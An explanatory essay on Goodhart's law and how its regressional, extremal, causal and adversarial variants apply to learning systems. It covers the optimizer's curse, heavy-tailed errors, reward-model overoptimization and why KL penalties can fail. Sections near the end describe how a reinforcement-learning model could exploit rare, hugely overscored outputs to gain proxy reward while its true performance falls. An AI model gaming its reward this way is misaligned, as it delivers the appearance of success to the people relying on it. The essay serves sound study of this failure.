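# Do the variants of Goodhart's law hold for every kind of learning system?

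## What are the four variants of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people turn it into a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, management and public policy later adopted it, as did researchers in machine learning, where a system improves by raising a score that rarely captures everything its builders want. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, split the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each requires different conditions for the measure to fail.

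### From monetary targets to a taxonomy

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust caused some of this, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that governments had targeted. Goodhart recounts this history in centralbankonline's *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person entry on a blog about central banking.

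At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*. He meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and claimed no deeper analysis behind it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

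Goodhart's explanation is that people whose results count towards a target have a reason to change their behaviour, and the authorities who set the target have a reason to ignore this so that they can claim success. This probably accounts for most of the pattern, but some of it would have appeared even if nobody had reacted. Each central bank chose the measure of money with the best record, and the best record out of several usually owes something to luck, so the chosen measure was likely to do worse afterwards anyway. The episode that gave the law its name may therefore have involved at least two different problems.

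Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed at least four ways a measure can fail under optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, added simple models and subtypes. By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization collapses the statistical relationship between what someone wants and the proxy they use for it.

### Choosing basketball players by height

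Some notation makes the four variants easier to compare. The goal, G, is the quantity that the person running the system wants to be high. The proxy, M, is the measurable quantity that they optimize in its place. The error is the proxy minus the goal, so that

M = G + error.

Suppose a coach wants able basketball players but can see only how tall the candidates are. Let G be a candidate's ability and M the ability predicted from their height, so that both are on the same scale and can be subtracted. The coach admits every candidate with M ≥ c. Raising the threshold c increases optimization pressure, the general term for how far a procedure pushes towards high proxy values.

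In regressional Goodhart, choosing a high proxy value also chooses a favourable error, so the goal falls short of the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but so do speed, skill and much else that the coach cannot see. Some candidates are therefore worse than their height suggests, and a coach who admits only the tallest will pick a disproportionate number of them. Garrabrant notes that the best player at the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, while a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the case where the goal G and the error are independent and normally distributed. If a candidate's proxy score is above average, the expected share of that surplus that comes from the goal is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). For example, if the variance of ability is three times that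 of the error, candidates who score four points above average on the proxy are on average three points above average in ability, and the other point is error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which proxy and goal were seen to agree. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A coach who had learned the link between height and basketball ability from ordinary players would have predicted that he would be a superb player. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. The coach may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line that works well between 1.8 and 2.1 metres but badly beyond. Or the rule may be right for ordinary heights while something else governs the extremes, as Wadlow's illness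 did. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are easy to confuse because both show up among the tallest candidates, but Garrabrant offers a test. When proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, the relationship between them stays the same at the extremes, so the extremal effect disappears but the regressional effect remains.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. Suppose the coach, who has so far only chosen among people as they are, gives the whole squad platform shoes. Everyone's measured height goes up, but nobody plays better. Garrabrant's own example reverses the roles, with a person who wants to be taller taking up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. Both people make the mistake of changing one of two correlated things in a way that does not affect the other.

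In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits the use of the proxy. Because the coach picks by height, candidates who know this and want a contract have a reason to lie about how tall they are, as Garrabrant suggests aspiring professionals might.

### Selection, intervention and the second agent

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, whereas causal Goodhart requires intervention. Selection picks among existing options by their proxy value, while intervention changes something in the world to raise the proxy. According to Garrabrant, causal Goodhart goes away when one samples a case with a high proxy value and does nothing to cause that value. He gives the example of choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. The choice does not change how well any of them performs, so a causal failure cannot arise, though the winner's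 score may still overstate its performance.

Intervention can do damage even when it is based on an accurate model. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who correctly models where the wind blows, then builds so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. They sort such cases by which link in the causal chain the intervention affects. They also note that when someone with a false belief about causes only selects, and doesn't intervene, the resulting problems are regressional or extremal, never causal.

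The adversarial variant involves a second agent, whose action may look just like a causal failure. If the coach hands out platform shoes, the failure is causal, but if a candidate turns up in them, it is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction for a teacher who changes grades. The failure is causal if the teacher is the person relying on the grades, and adversarial if the grades are meant to be a check on the teacher.

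They divide the adversarial cases into two families. In one, the agent already has its own aims and arranges for the other party's selection to serve them. In the other, the person in charge creates the problem by offering a reward, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In both families, the agent may cause the failure by worsening a regressional error, pushing into extreme cases or intervening. The adversarial variant is therefore defined by who causes the failure, and it can overlap with any of the others. That makes it the least tidy of the four, and in a reply under *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* the paper's co-author agreed that it was less clear than the rest. Garrabrant reads it as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

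### The learning systems

A learning system takes the coach's place in what follows, and five kinds matter.

In supervised learning, a system adjusts its internal parameters to give the right answers on a set of labelled training examples. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take G to be accuracy on new data from the same source, which nobody can compute because nobody has all the data, and M to be accuracy on the training examples. Overfitting occurs when M keeps improving at the expense of G, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law.

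Best-of-n is the simplest of the five procedures. A model produces n outputs, something scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, so this is purely selection, and n directly measures how strong the selection is.

Reinforcement learning changes the model by repeatedly scoring its outputs or actions and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the final model can be very different from the original. If the system can also run code, edit files or influence people, it can intervene as well as select.

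Evolutionary search keeps the best-scoring members of a population, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and repeats. Manheim and Garrabrant mention it as a special form of selection pressure, because the survivors of one generation determine which candidates are likely in the next.

Prompt revision rewrites the instructions given to a language model without changing its parameters. A person or a second model tries different wordings and keeps those that lead to higher scores.

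All five need an evaluator, which is whatever produces the proxy score. It can be a person, a test suite or a program. For language models it is often a reward model, a model trained on human or other judgements to score outputs. Usually, people mark which of two responses to the same request they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each response a single score. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning can then use such scores thousands of times without anyone having to judge the responses. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the judgements it learned from, and the gap between them is the error in M = G + error.

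Measuring that gap takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth of the labels for validation, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. With the smaller models as proxies, they could compute both G and M for every output. However, their "goal" includes any quirks of the large model.

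Comparing amounts of optimization takes one more tool. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a changed distribution of outputs lies from the original one. To compute it, one draws outputs from the changed model, takes for each the logarithm of how much more likely it is now than before, and averages. If nothing has changed the result is zero. Gao and colleagues use an exact formula for best-of-n:

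KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-2 comes to about 0.2 nats, best-of-1,000 to about 6 and best-of-60,000 to about 10, so each additional nat takes far more samples than the last. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers have to estimate the divergence from outputs. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization two different methods have done, because a model can drift far in directions unrelated to the score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a great deal.

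### What it means for the law to hold

If the coach in the earlier example accepts only candidates above 2.1 metres, height may barely predict who plays best within that group, because everyone is nearly the same height and the remaining differences in ability come from other factors. The law has then held in Goodhart's 1975 wording, since the regularity has collapsed. Yet the squad may still be much better than one picked at random. Someone who asks whether the law holds might be asking whether the correlation fades, whether the goal stops improving or whether it gets worse, and the answers can differ in the same case.

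Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes. They consider only cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold m, and examine what happens to the goal as m approaches the highest value the proxy can take.

| Outcome | Correlation of G and M above the threshold | Expected value of G above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | tends to its maximum |
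| Benign | tends to zero | tends to its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | no condition | tends to its minimum |

Where the goal has no upper limit, "tends to its maximum" means that it grows without bound. Normal distributions produce the benign outcome, even though it looks paradoxical at first. In the earlier example, the goal has three times the variance of an independent error. For high thresholds, the expected goal is about three quarters of m, so it rises with m. The correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, because most proxy values that pass the threshold are just above it. Regressional Goodhart is present throughout, since a quarter of the surplus goes to error, but it never stops the goal from rising.

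In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a weak outcome, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As the threshold rises, the expected goal increases, then levels off below 1. For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an error whose extreme values are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting hard on the proxy then mostly picks out enormous errors, and the expected goal falls to zero, the lowest value it can take.

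The outcomes overlap more than the table suggests. Any case that meets the condition for "strong" also meets the condition for "weak". The normal case fits both "none" and "benign" because its correlation is positive at every threshold and reaches zero only in the limit. The simplest approach is to give each case the most specific label that fits. The labels also differ between papers. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative correlation, so the normal case was "weak" in their scheme but is "benign" in the later one.

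All four outcomes describe what happens as pressure goes to its limit, which no actual system reaches. In experiments, researchers instead observe overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the goal falls. Gao and colleagues found it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, where the goal score first rose and later fell.

Overoptimization can occur without a strong outcome. Garrabrant describes a case in which proxy and goal follow a correlated normal distribution, except that no point can lie outside a large circle around the average. If you draw a moderate number of points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value will tend to be high too. As you draw more points, the one you keep moves towards the edge of the circle where the proxy is greatest, and there the goal is back to its average. The goal rises and then falls, but its average is well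 above its minimum, so the outcome is only weak. A strong outcome guarantees that the goal falls at some point, though the fall may begin only under more optimization pressure than anyone will ever apply. The goal can also fall temporarily when the outcome is "none" or "benign", because those definitions constrain only where the goal ends.

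## Does every imperfect proxy mislead whoever selects on it?

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the four variants because "it cannot be avoided". They argue that any measure someone optimizes will diverge from the goal among the highest scores unless the measure is exact. This could mean that the proxy overstates how good the chosen option is, which leaves whoever chose it disappointed, or that a better option was available. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone, and only missing a better option is close to unavoidable.

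### The regression formula

The formula that Gao and colleagues give for an independent, normally distributed goal and error has a short derivation. Let both have mean zero. Because M = G + error, the covariance of G and M is Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(error). Let

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

The quantity G − kM then has zero covariance with M, since Var(G) − k·Var(M) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so G − kM averages zero whatever the value of M. The expected goal at proxy value m is therefore

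E[G | M = m] = k·m.

If the goal has variance 1 and the error 0.25, k is 0.8.

The derivation requires only that someone picks by M, however they search for high values. k is the same for a coach choosing from a list of names and a program that samples from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring output. Stronger selection raises m but doesn't change k. The best of ten options has an average proxy value of 1.72 and an average goal value of 1.38. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.62 and 2.90, so the overstatement and the goal value both roughly double. Even picking the better of two options produces a small overstatement, so the effect doesn't require a powerful optimizer. A method that alters the population of options, as reinforcement learning does, may change the variances and therefore k. The same argument still applies if the new population is jointly normal with independent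 error.

Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the goal is normally distributed and the error is not, as long as the error stays within a narrow band. They point out that if this were the only kind of Goodhart effect, the goal would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments the goal eventually fell, so either the error did not meet the formula's assumptions, as a heavy-tailed error would not, or another variant was present.

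### When the proxy does not overstate

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If c is the covariance between them, the factor becomes

k = (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

With the same variances as before, 1 and 0.25, the results are:

| Covariance c | Expected goal at M = 1 | Correlation of G and M |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
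| −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| −0.40 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

At c = −0.25, the error is uncorrelated with the proxy, and the overstatement disappears. Such a proxy is calibrated, meaning that options with a score of m have an average goal value of m. At c = −0.40, the error is negatively correlated with the proxy, and the chosen option is better than its score.

A covariance of −0.40 is easy to produce. If every score from the proxy with independent error is multiplied by 0.6, the new error again has a variance of 0.25, and its covariance with the goal is exactly −0.40. Multiplying by 0.8 instead gives a calibrated proxy. Neither change affects which option scores highest. In the normal case, overstatement therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and anyone who knows k can remove it.

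Calibration can also arise without deliberate correction. Suppose the basketball coach predicts ability from the average performance of past players at each height, and the new candidates resemble those players. Candidates with a predicted ability of m will then have an average ability of m, whatever minimum prediction the coach requires. If the coach instead judged each candidate on a single trial game, luck would act as an independent error, and the top performers would later play worse, on average, than they did in the trial.

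### When a better option goes unchosen

Rescaling the scores does not fix the other problem, which is that selecting by proxy gives a lower goal value on average than selecting by the goal itself. With a correlation of 0.89, the best of ten options by proxy has an average goal value of 1.38, while the best of the ten by goal averages 1.54. Among 1,000 options the figures are 2.90 and 3.24. In both cases selecting by proxy achieves, on average, 89 per cent of the goal value that selecting by goal would, because this share equals the correlation when the scores are normally distributed. Garrabrant makes a similar comparison with percentiles, for proxies that correlate with the goal but are not meant to estimate it. At the same correlation of 0.89, the top 1 per cent by proxy average 2.38 on the goal, against 2.67 for the top 1 per cent by goal.

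The loss disappears only when the option that scores highest on the proxy is also the best on the goal. This happens if the proxy M equals the goal G plus a constant. A positive constant makes the proxy overstate every option, but the ranking stays correct, as it does for any proxy that always rises with the goal. The loss can also disappear with a short list of very unequal options. If no error is larger than 1 in either direction and the best option leads the rest by more than 2, the best option still scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant's "cannot be avoided" is therefore too strong for some short lists, but it is close to right for long ones. When proxy and goal are jointly normal with any correlation below one, the chance that the same option ranks first on both shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

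### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that many repeated studies of an option would average out to its true value, the recommended option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate.

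In their simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent normal errors. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 of the errors' standard deviation. With ten options, the excess is 1.54 standard deviations. Because the options are equally good, the analyst overestimates the value of the chosen option but loses nothing by choosing it.

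The excess shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. At a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the excess is 0.54 and the analyst picks the right option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the excess is 0.07 and the analyst is right 98 per cent of the time. The original paper gave the excess at one standard deviation as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

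The general proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the option with the highest estimate ("chosen") with the one that is truly best ("best"):

M(chosen) − G(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − G(best) ≥ M(best) − G(best).

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher goal value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the overstatement on the left must average zero or more. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

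However, the overstatement can be zero, for example when the estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst then picks an overestimate. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too high half the time and right on average. Something like this could happen with several plans for one oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. When all the errors are identical, the proxy equals the goal plus a constant for that decision.

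In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the "curse" does not mean the decision was bad. He considers an analyst who works through a decision tree, picks the better-looking option at each branch and then uses those estimates to value the whole tree. The total will be too high even if the choices are the best that the information allows. The harm comes when someone relies on that total, for instance to set a budget or to compare the plan with one that nobody has optimized.

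Unbiased estimates can still overstate the true value, because "unbiased" means only that the estimates for a given true value average out to that value. Someone who has just read an estimate needs to know the average true value for that estimate, which a calibrated proxy gives correctly.

### Why "just use Bayes" is not enough

Smith and Winkler's remedy uses the second average. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states a prior, a probability distribution over the true values, and describes how accurate the estimates are. The analyst then combines the prior with the estimates using Bayes' rule and ranks the options by their revised expected values. In the normal case with mean zero, the revision multiplies each score by k. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, the revision lowers expectations but doesn't change which option is chosen.

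If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice may change as well. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, gives an example with boxes of gold coins, each labeled with its number of coins plus some noise. One label is practically exact and reads 50. The labels on nine other boxes are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so a person who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the box labeled 50.

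Whether the correction prevents this mistake depends on the prior. The dice add noise with a standard deviation of about 8. Suppose that, before reading the labels, the chooser expects boxes to hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If we treat the prior and the noise as normal, the correction lowers the label of 60 to about 49, and the chooser takes the box with 50. With a prior standard deviation of 8 instead, the corrected value is about 52, and the chooser takes the wrong box.

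*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a case where the correction helps a great deal. The goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus an error of either +10 or −10, with equal probability. Someone who picks the option with the highest raw score out of ten is in effect choosing only among those whose error was +10. If there are five of these, the best has an average goal value of 1.16. A Bayesian can almost always tell the sign of the error from whether the score is near 10 or −10, and can remove it. The choice is then among all ten options, and the best averages about 1.54.

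Regressional Goodhart therefore looks like the easiest variant to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", though Demski and Garrabrant have two reservations. The calculation is often too large to carry out, and it is only trustworthy under what they call realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses the prior covers is true. Both problems arise when a learning system tries to predict how well a rule will perform on new data.

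Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, goes further and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional variant. The Bayesian correction ensures only that the chooser expects no disappointment according to its prior. If the prior is wrong, the chooser may keep overestimating and still fail to correct for it, because Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration. Demski would require calibration directly, meaning that nobody should be able to improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. A system that learns from its past errors can work towards this even when none of its hypotheses is true. One commenter on the post agreed that the true hypothesis must be among those considered (realizability), but hoped to secure this by defining the goal as the output of a specified procedure, so that the set of hypotheses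 includes it by construction.

Demski acknowledges that calibrated learning also has a limit, because a record of past errors helps little with scores that have hardly ever occurred, and strong selection favors those scores. *AISC team report* (2023) describes the same difficulty for Bayesian methods, where the best-looking actions tend to lie far from the cases the designers have data on, so the system has to fall back on its prior.

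If a second measurement is available, it offers a simpler way to get an unbiased estimate. Garrabrant suggests choosing with one proxy and judging the result with another whose error is independent, as people do when they hold back some of their data for testing. If the second proxy is unbiased, its average for the chosen options will match their average goal value, so this method needs no prior or value for k. In the example with k = 0.8, options that scored 3 on the first proxy would average 2.4 on the second. This works only if the second proxy has no influence on the choice. Averaging the two proxies before choosing would lead to better choices but leave no independent check.

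### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is just ordinary imperfection. A coach who cannot measure ability perfectly will not find the best player, which is obvious without Goodhart's law. Suppose that average ability rises with height across the whole range. Height was then a decent but imperfect guide before the coach used it, and it is no worse among the tallest candidates. Strathern's wording requires the measure to stop being good, and Goodhart's requires the regularity to collapse, but neither has happened here.

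The post's author considers either dropping regressional Goodhart and keeping the other three variants, or broadening the law to cover any failure to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy. The author prefers a version that counts only failures beyond the loss that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable, which excludes regressional Goodhart.

One reply is that this inevitable loss is larger than people expect. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) imagines that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. High intelligence never reduces wealth in this example, but the most intelligent person is still unlikely to be the richest. About 17 times as many people are at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence as are at least three above, and some of this larger group will be exceptionally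 conscientious. The objector accepts that the effect is arguably unintuitive and could be used to define the variant. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had drawn this connection more clearly, and the paper does list "tails come apart" as another name for the variant. But people's surprise doesn't show that anything changes under selection. When the variables are normally distributed, the chosen option achieves the same share of the best possible result among ten options as among 1,000.

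A stronger reply is that the correlation between proxy and goal does collapse under selection. The objection's author mentions that correlation usually falls when one looks only at a selected range, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. With k = 0.8 and independent error, the correlation is 0.89 in the whole population, 0.64 among the top 10 per cent by proxy and 0.53 among the top 1 per cent. Calibration cannot prevent this fall, because rescaling the scores leaves these correlations unchanged. The fall fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect.

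However, each extra point of proxy still brings 0.8 points of goal on average at every level, and the scatter around that average is the same. The proxy is therefore as useful as before for deciding whether to raise the cutoff again.

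## When does stronger selection make the true result worse?

When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the proxy correlates positively with the goal, stronger selection always raises the expected goal, even though the correlation weakens among the selected options. It can weaken very slowly. By a rule of thumb from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation stays strong until selection keeps only about two options in 10²².

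So when stronger selection makes the true result worse, the cause must be something the normal case leaves out. It may be a limit on which options can exist, or an error that behaves differently at its extremes.

### A boundary on what is possible

Garrabrant's cut-off normal distribution is an example of a limit on the options. Suppose proxy and goal each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and correlate at 0.9, but no point can lie more than 4 from the centre. At a proxy value of 2, the boundary hardly matters, and the expected goal is about 1.8. At 3, the correlation alone would give 2.7, but the boundary limits the goal to at most 2.65. That maximum falls to 1.94 at 3.5 and 0.89 at 3.9. At 4, the goal must be exactly 0, its average.

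Only about one draw in ten million has a proxy value above 3.5. Someone who tested this proxy on 10,000 draws would measure a correlation of 0.9 and see little sign of a problem. The correlation is real, but it can't be used to locate the boundary. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the everyday example of the human taste for sugar, which tracked nutrition while sugar was scarce.

### Heavy and light tails

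The tail of a distribution describes how quickly its extreme values become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(error > x) tends to infinity for every positive t, which means that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The tail of the error distribution determines how an option most likely reached a very high proxy value. Suppose the goal and the error are independent standard normal variables, and their sum, the proxy value, exceeds 10. Both may exceed 5, or the error alone may exceed 10. The first is about ten billion times more likely. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, it has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 10, while the chance that both exceed 5 is about two in a billion. Nearly all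 the top options then score high because of error alone, and their goal values are ordinary.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They consider only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value returns to its average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, because extreme selection is then no better than no selection. If the error's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound.

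Exponential errors are a borderline case. With a standard normal goal and an exponential error of mean 1, the expected goal rises and levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace the path for a power-law error and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected goal first rises, then drops sharply towards 0.5, its value without any selection. During the drop the correlation among the selected options is negative. Let the density of the error fall off as x^(−β), with β above 3. Among options with goal value g that pass a high threshold m, the average proxy value is

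m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among the options that pass, those with a lower goal value g tend to have higher scores. They need larger errors to pass, and a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that threshold.

For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can backfire when it keeps a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the whole population. This threshold is the top 14 per cent for a correlation of 0.99 and almost the top half for 0.9.

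The goal's tail also matters. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options tends to 1, so the proxy works better as selection gets stronger. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation can turn negative, but in one example this happens only around the top one in four million.

They also tried a log-normal error with the bounded goal and found numerically that the expected goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies to log-normal errors and implies that the expected goal eventually returns to its average.

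### Why a KL penalty can fail

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope this keeps the trained model near outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

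Suppose the starting model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³. If we change the model so that one output in 10,000 has a reward above a million, and otherwise leave its behaviour unchanged, the mean reward rises by about 150, because rewards above a million average 1.5 million. The KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, far less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. It is so small because making a rare event more common adds roughly the event's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability grew, here 0.0001 × log(10¹⁴). In a heavy-tailed distribution this logarithm grows more slowly than the reward, so a model can gain arbitrarily large proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

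If the goal is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the original must have almost the same expected value of the goal. But if the error is also light-tailed and is independent of the goal, the expected value of the goal for the best model under the KL penalty grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided the goal has no maximum.

These theorems prove that bad models with high reward and low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true result could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, as some systems do. Once a model gets most of its reward from rare outputs with huge reward errors, it can get more by making those errors larger. It can offset the added divergence by letting its ordinary answers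 get worse.

A bounded reward rules out the problem but may cause another. Stock trading profits, for example, are themselves heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Best-of-n avoids the severe form for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), because its reward grows only as a power of log n.

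### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

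Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts. A model that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, but it would diverge from Llama by 13 nats because Llama would almost never write the sequence. Ordinary selection gains far more reward for the same divergence.

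This is decent evidence against the extreme failure in these two models, but it is incomplete. With 16,000 samples, a flaw that affects one output in 100,000 has only a 15 per cent chance of showing up. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the proxy rather than the error. The proxy can be light-tailed while the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. A model with a limited input length also has only finitely many possible rewards, so "heavy-tailed" can only describe them over the range that matters.

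### When the error depends on the goal

Light tails don't explain why the goal score eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that goal and error were not independent, because optimizing for a large error may favour outputs with features that people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments might instead have had heavy tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

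Dependence between the goal and the error can do harm even when every error is normal with mean zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal, and the proxy equals the goal except when the goal lies between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in this middle range, because their scores vary most, so the expected goal cannot keep growing. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. The correct limit is 1, because an option near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score than one near the bottom, and at very high scores this difference is enough that options near the top dominate. Their point still holds, because with an independent normal error the expected goal would grow without limit.

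In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for bounded goals. If the error is normally distributed but its spread varies with the goal, extreme selection leads to the goal value with the largest spread. Best-of-n therefore ends at the worst options when their scores are the noisiest. In simulations where the goal had mean 0, this made the result worse than choosing at random. In one failing case the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a routine check of how well it orders options would have looked reassuring.

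*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when such a failure sets in. Suppose both right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores. Right answers score d higher on average, but the standard deviation of wrong answers is larger by s. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

n = exp(d² / 2s²).

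With d = 1 and s = 0.25, this is about 3,000 samples, and with s = 0.5 it is about seven. The formula gives only the rough scale of the turn, but it shows how sensitive the turn is to a modest difference in spread.

The result can be even worse when the error depends on the goal and has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the goal can be arbitrarily bad, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value. Only the heaviness of the error's tail changes, and it is heaviest for the worst options. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal falls to minus infinity. Checking the proxy's bias and variance at each goal value would not reveal the danger.

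Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter tail can make things worse, which is the opposite of what the independent case suggests. In their example of a strong outcome, where large errors tend to come with low goal values, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With a minimum error of 1 and a tail parameter b, where higher b means a lighter tail, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

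(1/m)^(b−1).

At m = 10, this is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. An error of a given size is rarer when the tail is lighter, so in this construction it requires an even lower goal value.

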